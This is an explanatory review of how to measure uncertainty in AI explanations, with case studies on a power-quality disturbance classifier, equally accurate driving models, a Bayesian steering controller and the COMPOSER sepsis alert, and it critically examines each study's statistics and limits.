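The intervals from BayesLIME and its successors don't account for differences between equally accurate models. In *A Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explanations in Power Quality Disturbance Classification*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) try to capture some of those differences. They generate 100 slightly altered versions of a neural network that classifies disturbances in the electricity supply, then measure how much the versions' explanations of the same disturbance vary.

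The paper describes the method as one for "deployed" classifiers, meaning ones that are already trained. Its tests used synthetic waveforms and a small set of field recordings, and no grid operator used the method.

### Naming a disturbance

In a 50 Hz supply, the voltage follows a smooth wave that repeats 50 times a second. A sag is a drop to between 10% and 90% of the normal voltage, lasting from half a cycle to a minute. A swell is a rise of at least 10% over the same range of durations, and an interruption is a fall almost to zero. Other disturbances distort the shape of the wave. They include harmonics (unwanted waves at multiples of the main frequency), flicker (a repeated rise and fall in the wave's height) and brief transients, notches and spikes.

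Power-grid disturbances can make industrial control systems and other sensitive equipment fail. A wrong label is less directly dangerous than a wrong sepsis alarm. Harm would arise if, for example, engineers misread a fault and left a vulnerable machine unprotected.

The classifier receives ten cycles of voltage, or 640 measurements, and gives a probability for each of 15 disturbance types and for a normal waveform. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi trained it on 12,960 noise-free synthetic waveforms, and it correctly classified about 98% of similar test waveforms.

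The method used to explain a label is occlusion. The software replaces one cycle of the waveform with zeros, runs the classifier again and records how far the label's probability falls, which is the score for that window. It repeats this at 73 positions, moving the window an eighth of a cycle each time. For example, if the classifier gives the label "sag" a probability of 0.98 and blanking the fourth cycle lowers it to 0.40, that window scores 0.58. If blanking the ninth cycle lowers it only to 0.97, that window scores 0.01. Each measurement's attribution is the average score of the windows that cover it, and the 640 attributions form a map of the waveform.

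Unlike LIME, occlusion uses no random sampling, so it always gives the same map for the same network and waveform. All the variation among the 100 maps therefore comes from the networks, not the explainer.

### Turning one network into a hundred

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for the parameters of a network like this one. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi use the Laplace approximation, which estimates it from the shape of the training loss (the measure of error that training minimizes). Training ends at a set of parameters θ* where the loss is low. Close to that point, the loss L is shaped roughly like a bowl:

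L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. In Bayesian terms, the loss, including its penalty on large parameters, is the negative logarithm of the posterior plus a constant. A bowl-shaped loss therefore corresponds to a normal distribution:

θ ~ Normal(θ*, H⁻¹)

A parameter gets a small variance if changing it slightly would make the network fit the data much worse, and a large variance if changing it hardly affects the fit.

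For a neural network, H is too large to invert, so Chen, Yu and Muttaqi keep only its diagonal and treat the parameters as independent. In a companion paper on the general framework, Chen and colleagues write the resulting variance of each parameter as:

variance = 1 ÷ (s × F + λ)

Here F is the curvature estimated from the training data, λ is the precision of the prior, and s is a scaling factor that the developers choose. The software draws 100 sets of parameters from these distributions, and each set gives a complete classifier without retraining. Fitting the distributions took less than two minutes on a graphics processor. Fitting requires the training data, so a utility that bought only the finished model could not do it.

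Next, the software makes an occlusion map with each of the 100 networks and sorts the 100 scores at every point on the waveform. About 95 of the scores are at or above the 5th percentile, so a map of 5th percentiles highlights only the places that score high in nearly all the networks. A 95th-percentile map also includes places that score high in only a few. The explanation band is the gap between the two percentiles. Bykov and colleagues had earlier drawn such percentile maps for Bayesian neural networks.

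One example shows why the band might be useful. Three of the sampled networks correctly labeled a waveform as flicker combined with a sag. One network's map highlighted the sag, another's the flicker, and the third's both. An engineer who saw only one of these maps could not have known that the other two were just as plausible.

### Whether the maps find the disturbance

With synthetic data, researchers know exactly where each disturbance begins and ends. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi scored the maps against these positions in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that lies inside the disturbance. For the overlap score, they selected as many top-ranked points as the disturbance contains, then divided the number of selected points inside the disturbance by the number of points that were selected, inside the disturbance, or both.

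On 7,500 test waveforms, the 5th-percentile map had a relevance mass accuracy of 0.691, compared with 0.671 for the original network's single map. The difference is small but statistically clear (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.022). The 5th-percentile map had a slightly worse overlap score, 0.710 against 0.718. The 25th-percentile map matched the single map on overlap and had a relevance mass accuracy of 0.685.

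The averages hide large differences between disturbance types. Eight of the 15 types, such as harmonics and flicker, affect nearly the whole waveform, so almost any map scores close to 1. The improvement in relevance mass came from only three types:

- swells, from 0.449 to 0.609;
- oscillatory transients, from 0.639 to 0.727;
- sags, from 0.580 to 0.643.

For interruptions, no percentile improved on the single map. Relevance mass accuracy fell from 0.340 for the single map to 0.324 at the 5th percentile and 0.171 at the 95th. This happens because occlusion replaces parts of the waveform with zeros. The voltage during an interruption is already close to zero, so the replacement changes almost nothing and the most important part of the waveform gets a low score.

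This is a known weakness of replacing values with zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites earlier work in which zero replacements gave poor and unreliable results, and concludes that the choice must suit the application. A normal sine wave would probably be a better replacement, because replacing an interruption would then restore the normal waveform. Sampling more networks cannot solve the problem with zeros, because all of them receive the same nearly unchanged waveform.

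The results for interruptions also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, which used noisy training data, relevance mass accuracy for interruptions rose with the percentile, from 0.237 for the single map to 0.324 at the 95th. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi therefore recommended high percentiles for ambiguous events such as interruptions, but in the revised experiments the 95th percentile gives the worst map for an interruption. They now describe their table of best percentiles as exploratory, because they chose the percentiles from the same test results. Developers who want to display one percentile for each type of disturbance would need to choose it on separate data, and again whenever they retrain the classifier.

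Localization is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. A network could get the right label from the wrong part of the waveform, and a faithful map of that network would score badly. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi therefore also ran a removal test, like BayLIME's, on 300 waveforms. A lower score is better because it means the classifier's confidence fell faster. The average of the 100 maps scored 0.263 and the single map 0.294. The 5th-percentile map, which they suggest as the default, also scored 0.294.

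### What an operator would have seen in noise

Field measurements contain noise, but the classifier's training data had none. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi added random noise to the test waveforms at three levels. At 30 decibels, the signal has a thousand times the power of the noise, and at 10 decibels only ten times.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy | Mean band width |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.983 | 0.117 |
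| 30 dB | 0.503 | 0.138 |
| 20 dB | 0.300 | 0.134 |
| 10 dB | 0.124 | 0.155 |

At 30 decibels, half the labels were wrong, but the average band was only 18% wider than on clean data. At 10 decibels, seven labels in eight were wrong and the band was about a third wider. An operator watching the band would have had little reason to suspect that the classifier had stopped working.

The band also did not widen steadily as conditions worsened. Between 30 and 20 decibels, accuracy fell by another 20 percentage points while the band narrowed slightly. Adding background harmonics to the 30-decibel waveforms lowered accuracy to 0.460 and narrowed the band to 0.125. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi conclude that wide bands were associated with degraded conditions, which is true when those conditions are compared with clean data. But an alarm threshold needs a band width that separates reliable labels from unreliable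 ones, and there is no obvious choice based on these averages.

The experiment also computed every map for the true label, which an operator would not have. This makes little difference when the classifier is right 98% of the time, but at 10 decibels most of the maps show the evidence for a label that the classifier did not choose. The experiment did not measure the bands around explanations of the labels the classifier did choose, which could be wider or narrower.

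Noise seemed to degrade the maps less than the labels. At 10 decibels, the 5th-percentile map had a relevance mass accuracy of 0.600, compared with 0.665 without noise. For the few waveforms that the classifier still classified correctly, the accuracy was 0.91. This is higher than the average on clean data, probably because the disturbances it could still recognize were mostly those that fill the whole waveform and are easy to localize.

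The companion paper suggests that noise can change the maps considerably. Chen and colleagues compared maps averaged over five networks before and after adding noise. For the seven disturbance types that do not fill the waveform, the correlation between the two maps was 0.29 at 30 decibels and 0.11 at 20. Stretching the waveform's height by 5% gave a correlation of 0.66. An operator could therefore see a very different explanation of the same event after a modest increase in noise. The band would not reflect this input uncertainty, because it shows only how the maps vary between networks for one fixed waveform.

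### Unfamiliar recordings

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi also tested whether band width could reveal distribution shift. They compared it with predictive entropy, a standard uncertainty measure that is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one label. One group of unfamiliar inputs was synthetic, with a main frequency of 47 or 52 Hz instead of 50. The other consisted of 104 windows from field recordings of sags, which Florencias-Oliveros, Espinosa-Gavira and colleagues published in *Real-life Power Quality Sags*. The recordings cover five years on the University of Cádiz's own network.

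The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar waveform gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Unfamiliar input | Predictive entropy | Band width |
|---|---|---|
| 47 Hz | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 52 Hz | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Field recordings | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Band width was useless for the unusual frequencies but did better than entropy on the field recordings, where the mean width rose from 0.111 to 0.200. The classifier still gave high-confidence predictions for many of these recordings, even though the sampled networks' explanations differed on which parts of the waveform mattered. This is the paper's best evidence that an explanation band can contain information the prediction lacks.

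The evidence is still limited. With so few windows, each field result has a margin of error of about 0.06 or 0.07 by a standard approximation, so the ranges for entropy and band width overlap slightly. The true margin is probably larger, because up to four windows came from the same recording. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi accept that an operational detector would need larger field datasets and a calibrated threshold.

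The test also does not measure whether an operator could tell which field recordings the classifier has mislabeled. After installation, every waveform is a field recording, so a signal that distinguishes field recordings from synthetic ones would raise the alarm constantly. All the field recordings came from one university and focused on sags, so they provide no evidence about real swells or interruptions.

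The paper's two detailed examples, both field sags, give a more favourable impression. Two networks trained from different random seeds labeled both sags correctly, and the widest of the four bands, at 0.053, belonged to the least confident prediction. But all four bands were much narrower than the average of 0.200 for the 104 windows, which the researchers had cut from the recordings without selecting them by hand. The two examples therefore don't represent what the display would usually look like.

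### What determines the width of the band

Developers partly choose the bands' width when they set s and λ. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi chose an s of 10¹¹ and a λ of 10⁵ because, with these values, the sampled networks had about the same accuracy and predictive entropy as the original on held-out data. The standard formula would set s to 1 if F is a total over the training waveforms, or to 12,960 if it is an average. Their much larger s makes the sampled networks far more alike.

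The large factor has a practical reason. In the companion paper, Chen and colleagues needed a similarly large one because the unscaled curvature made the posterior too wide. However, the matching rule cannot establish how much the networks should differ, because a hundred exact copies of the original would match its accuracy and entropy perfectly but produce a band with no width.

Dividing both s and λ by four would double the standard deviation of every parameter. If the maps respond roughly in proportion, the average band on clean data would widen from 0.117 to about 0.23, even though the data and the original network would be the same. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi tested how their localization scores depend on the number of samples and the size of the blank window, but not on the scale of s and λ. A band can still be useful for ranking waveforms from one classifier, but its absolute width has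 little meaning until someone checks it against errors in the field.

The coverage guarantee does not settle the matter either. With 100 networks, the range from the 5th-ranked to the 95th-ranked score should contain one more network's score 89% of the time, or (95 − 5) ÷ 101. This holds for any shape of distribution, but only if the new network comes from the same approximate posterior. The guarantee also applies to each point on the waveform separately, so a new network's map can fall outside the band at one or more of its 640 points much more often than 11% of the time.

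Chen and colleagues checked this kind of coverage with bands built from 20 networks. The nominal 90% bands contained 81.7% of new Laplace scores, slightly below the 83.1% expected for so few networks. Drawing more networks would bring the coverage closer to 90% but would not correct any error in the approximate posterior.

The guarantee also does not cover the physical cause of the disturbance, and a narrow band can be in the wrong place. For example, a notch is much shorter than the one-cycle blank window, and only about 3% of the relevance fell on the notch in every percentile map from the 5th to the 95th. A wide band does not necessarily mean poor localization either, since flicker and its combinations had the widest bands on clean data but almost perfect localization scores.

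### Why deep ensembles did better in the companion paper

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. In the companion paper, an ensemble of five had the best overlap score. But when Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared the same methods, all the ensemble's maps scored worse than the original network's single map. The overlap scores below are for the average of each method's maps.

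| Paper | Single map | Laplace | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion framework | 0.651 | 0.652 | 0.671 |
| Chen, Yu and Muttaqi | 0.718 | 0.700 | 0.699 |

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi suggest that deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation explore different sets of networks. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks trained from different random starting points reach quite different solutions, while networks sampled from around a single training run make similar predictions. The Laplace approximation samples around a single trained solution. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes it as a local estimate, not a faithful description of all plausible parameters. Laplace networks therefore tend to agree about the main evidence, and taking a low percentile of their maps removes individual differences. Ensemble members can rely on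 different parts of the waveform, so combining their maps may blur the result.

The choice of summary explains part of the reversal. When Chen, Yu and Muttaqi averaged the maps, Laplace and the ensemble scored almost the same. Laplace was clearly ahead only with percentile maps, scoring 0.718 at the 25th percentile against 0.676 for the ensemble.

But the summary cannot explain why the ensemble beat the single map in the companion paper, since the ensemble's 25th-percentile map also beat it, scoring 0.663. The classifiers and data also differed between the papers. For the companion paper, Chen and colleagues used a much smaller network and noisy waveforms, and their single map had an overlap score of only 0.291 for sags, compared with 0.667 in the other paper. Averaging several independent networks probably helps more when each map contains a lot of random error, but this is a guess because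 neither paper changed one factor at a time. The ensemble also did better only on overlap, and its relevance mass accuracy was the lowest of the four methods in the companion paper.

The method with the cleanest maps is not necessarily the best source of an explanation band for safety purposes. The ensemble's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the original network's, so its members resemble the equally accurate sepsis models that rank lactate and heart rate differently. The disagreement among the ensemble's members is the model uncertainty that an assessor would want to see before release. The Laplace band leaves out most of this uncertainty, which improves its localization scores.

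### The cost, and when to withhold an explanation

Each explanation with 100 networks requires 7,400 runs of the classifier. Computing one took 12.8 seconds on a server's CPU, compared with 0.13 seconds for a single map, and still took 9.7 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. The sags in the Cádiz dataset all lasted less than three seconds, so an operator would receive the explanation after the event was over, which is acceptable for later review but too slow for live advice.

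Ten networks would take 1.3 seconds, and the localization scores hardly changed with so few. The band would degrade more, because even the range from the lowest to the highest of ten scores should contain a new network's score only 82% of the time (9 ÷ 11).

An option that needs less computation is to decide whether an explanation is worth computing. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) bases this decision on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge. The paper measures it by how much the predicted probability varies across several models or several randomized runs of one model. If it is high, the software either switches to a more thorough explanation method or withholds the explanation. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) had already proposed rejecting explanations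 in such cases and telling the user that the model lacks training.

To test the idea, Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to wine, bean and rice records and checked whether the SHAP rankings stayed the same. Rankings were clearly less stable for records with high epistemic uncertainty. The researchers then withheld the explanations for the most uncertain half of the records. Of the explanations that remained, 99.6% were stable for beans, 100% for rice and 73.5% for wine. Their figures imply that the proportions without filtering were about 81% for beans, 88% for rice and 64% for wine, so the gain for wine was modest. The filter also discarded around 40% of the stable explanations in each dataset.

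The method did not always help. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, withholding half of the explanations reduced average stability from 0.747 to 0.725. Mikriukov and colleagues note that the filter works poorly when the model is about equally uncertain everywhere, and that each dataset needs its own threshold.

They also report that explanations of low-uncertainty predictions were more faithful, because removing the top-ranked inputs changed those predictions more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on stability because they measured the change in log-odds. Confident predictions start further from an even split on that scale, which gave them more room to move.

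For the grid classifier, checking the predictions of 100 sampled networks takes only 100 runs, or about 0.13 seconds on the same CPU. But mutual information, which measures how much these predictions disagree, had an AUROC of only 0.55 on the field recordings, compared with 0.73 for band width. A filter based on it would have let through many waveforms whose explanations varied widely between networks. This does not contradict the results of Mikriukov and colleagues, who varied the input to a fixed model, whereas Chen, Yu and Muttaqi varied the network itself. A utility could use the quick check to catch unusual frequencies, on which mutual information scored 0.65 to 0.70, but it would still need the 12.8-second calculation to find the field recordings with wide bands.

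## Self-driving: equally accurate models that give different reasons

The hundred networks in the grid study were slight variations on one trained classifier. Researchers in automated driving have instead trained many models separately on the same data, using recorded traffic, and compared the reasons behind their predictions. Others, working in a simulator, have built a Bayesian steering controller and a way to combine explanations from many sampled networks. Neither project put a system on the road.

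Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set is a group of models trained on the same data that perform within a chosen margin of the best one. The three hypothetical sepsis models that disagreed about lactate form a small Rashomon set.

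### From a street scene to a graph

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving videos. Another dataset, DriveLM, labels the objects that matter to the driver's decision in some of these videos. The two datasets together provided 2,131 scenes in which the car took a recorded action, such as going straight slowly or steering left at normal speed.

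Software turns five frames of video into a graph. Each object becomes a node, and a line joins any two objects that appear in the same frame. Labels on the line describe how far apart the objects are (from "very close" to "very far"), how they move relative to each other and how they are positioned.

The models have to identify the object that caused the car's action. Spieker and colleagues built two kinds:

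- Boosted decision trees look at the car and one other object at a time, and score which action that object might have caused. The object with the highest score for the recorded action is the answer.
- Graph neural networks take in the whole scene and predict the action. An attribution method then finds the object that contributed most to the recorded action.

The researchers trained 100 tree models and 116 graph networks from different random seeds. They kept all 100 tree models and the 32 graph networks that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance on held-out scenes. They then used SHAP to rank the 42 or 45 features that describe the relevant object and its relation to the car, for each model. These rankings can differ even when two models both pick the pedestrian, because one relies on the pedestrian being close and the other on the pedestrian moving towards the car.

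### How far the models agreed

Kendall's W measures agreement between whole rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings.

| Models | All predictions | Correct object only |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With m models, random rankings have an expected W of 1/m, or about 0.03 for 32 graph networks, so the networks' 0.07 is barely better than chance. It corresponds to an average correlation of 0.04 between two networks' rankings, compared with 0.31 for the trees. However, W gives disagreements near the bottom of a ranking as much weight as those near the top, and engineers rarely care about the order of the least important features.

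Spieker and colleagues interpret the higher scores for correct predictions as a sign of more consistent reasoning, at least among the trees. Part of the increase may instead come from comparing fewer models, since those that pick the wrong object in a scene are excluded and chance agreement is higher among the rest. With only four models left, random rankings would be expected to score 0.25. The maximum score for correct graph-network predictions was 1.00, which is also the score when only one model remains.

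Spieker and colleagues also used Fleiss' kappa, which measures whether models have the same features in their top k, regardless of order. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is meant to represent chance. For the most influential features it was between 0.6 and 0.9, which they call reassuring. But the version of kappa they cite assumes that two models would agree half the time by chance. If only the top feature out of 42 counts as important for each model, any two models agree on at least 40 features, because those features are unimportant for both. Choosing features at random would therefore give a kappa of about 0.91 for the top feature and 0.58 for the top five.

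Longer lists give better evidence of agreement. With 20 features, random choice would score almost zero, and the trees' kappa held up better than the graph networks' as the lists grew. The trees seem to share some of their reasons, but the evidence that the graph networks do is much weaker. However, the study did not measure how much SHAP scores vary when the software explains the same network twice, so the explainer may have caused some of the disagreement.

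### Why did the car brake?

Suppose a car brakes when a person is on the crossing and a ball is rolling into the street. Either object would justify stopping. Spieker and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they cannot tell from their data whether models that give different reasons rely on equally good ones or whether some rely on accidental patterns.

The models in this study learned to match recorded actions with nearby objects, but they did not drive the car. If an engineer uses one of them to explain a separate braking system, the explanation describes how that model links scenes to actions, and an equally accurate model might give a different explanation. The engineer would have to explain the braking system itself to learn what it computed.

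Once the engineer has done that, the alternatives matter mainly for the next version. Retraining could replace a model that relies on distance with one that relies on direction of movement, and the accuracy figures might not change.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* how such hidden differences can matter later. They trained 100 networks to copy an ideal driver in a simulated taxi game. They used software that works through every situation a network can reach, and confirmed that 82 behaved identically over five jobs. Many of the 82 still ranked inputs such as fuel and location differently.

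The researchers then gave five of these networks longer tasks. When the task had seven jobs, one network always succeeded, one succeeded with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never succeeded. No test on the original task could have distinguished them. The feature rankings might not have either, because Gross and colleagues did not link any particular ranking to failure. A safety assessor who finds that models rank features differently therefore has good reason to test them under new conditions, but the difference does not identify which model will fail.

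### A controller with a bound on its safety

A Bayesian controller contains alternative models within a single system. Falconmore's Oxford thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (2022), describes one that steers a car in Carla, an open-source driving simulator. This work extends research that first appeared in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019).

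The network receives a small greyscale image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle. Its image-processing layers stay fixed, while the weights in its final layers have a posterior, which the software samples to produce many networks. With an obstacle ahead, half of these networks might steer left and half right. Their average would aim straight at the obstacle, so the controller takes the most likely angle. It also reports its decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose angle is close to the chosen one.

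To bound the probability that the car stays safe, Falconmore runs a scenario repeatedly and counts how often the car remains inside set boundaries. The number of runs, n, must satisfy:

n > ln(2/γ) ÷ (2θ²)

Here θ is the margin of error and γ is the permitted probability that the estimate misses by more than that margin. The formula requires 738 simulation runs when both are 0.05 and about 26,500 when both are 0.01. The thesis gives 3,516 for the stricter case, which is far too few, apparently because the calculation used the desired confidence of 0.99 in place of γ.

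Falconmore compared three ways to approximate the posterior on a roundabout, after training in clear weather only. Across several weather conditions, the estimated probability of a safe run was:

- 0.91 for variational inference, which fits normal distributions to the weights;
- 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights through a long simulated process;
- 0.58 for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random.

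The margin was 0.05 in each case. Dropout had a perfect score in clear weather and 0.87 before the calculation included rain. The bound's reliability therefore depends on the list of conditions used to calculate it, and the bound does not cover differences between the simulator and a real road. Even the best controller left its boundaries in about one run in eleven.

### Explanations that are enough to fix the answer

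The thesis also develops explanations for Bayesian networks, but Falconmore tested them on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, not on the driving controller.

They build on the optimal robust explanation, which is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. If those inputs stay the same, no change to the others within stated limits can alter the prediction. A developer can also penalize particular inputs instead of just counting them. Verification software proves the guarantee for every permitted change instead of testing a sample, which can mislead. Anchors, a popular method that looks for similar sets by sampling, reached an average precision of 0.996 on film reviews with one type of network, yet only 12.5% of its explanations passed verification.

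For a Bayesian network, the software finds all the smallest sufficient sets for each sampled network. The full collection of these sets is the Bayes-optimal robust explanation. A covering explanation is the single set that appears for the most networks, and the software reports the share of networks it appears for.

In a made-up example, five sampled networks all tell a car to brake:

| Network | Smallest sufficient sets |
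|---|---|
| 1 | {pedestrian} |
| 2 | {pedestrian}, {brake lights ahead} |
| 3 | {pedestrian} |
| 4 | {ball, brake lights ahead} |
| 5 | {ball, brake lights ahead} |

The covering explanation is {pedestrian}, with a probability of 3/5. In networks 1 to 3, the pedestrian alone guarantees braking under any permitted change to the rest of the scene.

An average saliency map, which shows each input's mean score across the networks, offers no such guarantee. Suppose each network divides a score of 1 equally among the inputs in its sets. The averages are then 0.5 for the pedestrian, 0.3 for the brake lights and 0.2 for the ball, so a reader would probably take the pedestrian and the brake lights as the reason. That pair is not a smallest sufficient set for any of the five networks, and it does not guarantee braking in networks 4 and 5.

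The covering explanation has a weakness too, because it does not show the runner-up. The ball and brake lights appear together for only two networks, but they guarantee braking in network 2 as well, which needs only the brake lights. They are therefore sufficient in three networks, as many as the pedestrian. The reported probability is a lower bound on how often a set guarantees the answer. A display for engineers should also list the main alternatives.

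The probability is also an estimate. Falconmore used 100 sampled networks, which gives a margin of about 0.14 at 95% confidence by the formula above. The software picks the set with the highest share, so that share will tend to be slightly too high.

The covering probability averaged 0.63 on 50 film reviews of up to ten words, but it varied widely even when all the sampled networks made the same prediction. For one review, the entire covering explanation was a filmmaker's name, with a probability of 1. A developer would want to find this kind of flaw before release.

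For digits and traffic signs, Falconmore built covering explanations from SHAP and two other attribution methods, which do not prove that the highlighted pixels are sufficient. The explanations had very low probabilities when the sampled networks had to yield the same exact set of pixels, and considerably higher ones when any set whose combined score passed a threshold counted.

### Disagreements that each approach can miss

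A posterior around one trained network, like the Laplace posterior for the grid classifier, tends to miss models that solve the problem differently. In *Deep Ensembles*, the gap between sampled and separately trained image classifiers grew as the problems got harder and the networks more powerful. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from training several full networks, which is also among the most computationally demanding options.

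The Carla controllers are even more restricted because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which can in principle explore very different solutions, varied only their final layers. If the fixed layers discard the part of the image that shows a ball, no sampled controller can steer in response to it, and an explanation band would show complete agreement that the ball was irrelevant.

Separately trained models can reveal that kind of disagreement, but the share of models giving each reason is hard to interpret. If the ball is the main reason in 30 of 100 models, the posterior probability that it is the main reason is not necessarily 30%. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that ordinary ensembles are not guaranteed to sample from the right distribution. Each model also settles at one low point of the training loss, so the ensemble leaves out smaller variations around that point. According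 to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, even adding unlimited models does not solve this.

Separately trained models do not always differ either. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) cites an ensemble whose members all converged on nearly the same function. Developers therefore need to check that their models differ before they treat agreement as reassuring. A Rashomon set also depends on the performance margin and the type of model. Spieker and colleagues would have reported a different level of disagreement if they had built only trees or only graph networks.

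Both approaches also miss errors that all the models share, such as ignoring a ball because the training videos contained none.

### Seconds on the road, hours in review

Only the confidence measure in these studies is fast enough for live use, as computing it added microseconds to each steering decision. In one Carla test, a parked car blocked an unfamiliar road, and the controller slowed down or braked when confidence fell or the sampled networks disagreed strongly. With variational inference, the probability of a safe run rose from 0.00 to 0.90. Falconmore set the warning thresholds after observing how uncertainty changed as the car approached an obstacle, so the result may not apply to other hazards.

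With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, warnings began about 20 metres before a collision, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 1.4 seconds. A driver could hardly read a list of reasons in that time, let alone judge whether a probability of 0.6 makes the pedestrian a convincing reason. It makes more sense for the car to respond automatically to low confidence and save the explanation for later.

Robust explanations also take too long to compute. For a single ordinary network and a short text, the average time ranged from about one minute to one hour, depending on the size of the permitted changes, and some cases were unfinished after 24 hours. The Bayesian version repeats this computation for every sampled network. Falconmore reports that the verification tools available in 2022 could not handle larger networks or high-dimensional inputs such as images.

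Engineering review is a better fit because it allows time for retraining and computation. A roundabout safety test took about 1.5 hours on one desktop graphics processor. Falconmore suggests using robust explanations to check that a car always relies on the traffic light's pixels when deciding whether to stop. Developers could run the same check across a Rashomon set to see whether retraining might remove that reliance.

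An accident investigator cannot use a Rashomon set to explain the installed model, but can use a Bayesian controller's sampled networks because they are part of the installed system. If 55 of them favoured steering left and 45 right, that split describes what the car computed. Investigators could recover it only if the car had recorded the camera image and the exact weights the software drew at that moment.

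## Clinical decision support: sepsis alarms, scans and risk scores

The grid and driving studies used recorded or simulated data, so no one acted on the explanations. In medicine, two emergency departments at UC San Diego have used a sepsis model called COMPOSER to alert nurses about real patients. It gives reasons for each alarm and withholds predictions for patients unlike those in its training data, but the alert doesn't show how uncertain the reasons are. So far, researchers have measured the uncertainty of such reasons only on stored slides and records.

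### How COMPOSER withholds a prediction

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, trained and tested it on records from two American hospital systems.

Before it gives a risk score, the software checks whether the patient's record resembles records it has seen before. It holds two sets of stored examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates:

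p = (stored examples at least as unusual as the new record) ÷ (all stored examples in the set)

The model makes a prediction if p is above 0.05 for either set, and otherwise labels the case "indeterminate". Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 80 examples in the sepsis set are at least as unusual as the new patient's record, p is 0.08 for that set and the model gives a risk score. If the counts are 30 in one set and 40 in the other, the p values are 0.03 and 0.04, so the model gives no score.

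If new patients were just like the stored examples, this rule would reject at most about 5% of them. In the emergency departments, it rejected 14% to 16% of the hours without sepsis and 7% to 10% of the hours with it. The researchers had chosen the stored examples partly by how much data was missing and how well the model predicted them, which probably explains the difference. An indeterminate result therefore means the record is unlike a selected group of examples that the model handles well. In a typical test group, the rule rejected every relevant hour for only about 1% of patients with sepsis.

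Shashikumar and colleagues credit the rejections with reducing false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models. But the ordinary neural network in that comparison also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving old measurements less weight, so the figure does not isolate the effect of withholding predictions.

The researchers also accept that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. The alert appears only when a risk score passes a threshold, so a nurse presumably sees no alarm in either case, even though only the low score provides some evidence that the patient is safe.

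Each alarm lists the model's top reasons, which come from relevance scores, a type of feature attribution. Neither the 2021 paper nor the later study of patients describes any measure of uncertainty for these scores. COMPOSER estimates uncertainty only for its predictions. An equally accurate version of the network might list different reasons for the same alarm, and the nurse would see no sign of this.

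*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later addition to COMPOSER that also deals with predictive uncertainty. When COMPOSER's score fell in a range where its alarms were often wrong, a language model was used to weigh 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

### Deaths before and after the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who arrived before the alert went live in December 2022 with 1,152 who arrived in the following five months. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after.

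The reported benefit is larger than that difference. A statistical model that adjusted for season, age, illness severity and other factors estimated that mortality would have been 11.4% without the alert, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. Of this, 0.8 points is an observed fall, and the other 1.1 points depend on the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible for a period from December to April but cannot be checked directly.

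Boussina and colleagues list several other limits. They did not randomize patients, and they had no comparison group from the same months because all their emergency departments used the alert. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. This matters because only about one alarm in five had been correct in earlier tests at the chosen threshold.

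Nurses told the system that they would notify a physician immediately in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. For one example patient, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours when the nurse chose this response and 14.5 hours when the nurse suspected no infection. Faster treatment could explain how the alert saved lives, but nurses were probably more likely to notify a physician about patients who already looked infected, who would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

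The study also provides no evidence on whether the listed reasons helped, because no group of nurses saw the alarm without them. Staff training and months of preparation came with the alert too. The study supports a package of prediction, withheld predictions, training and regular performance checks, and the explanations in that package had no intervals.

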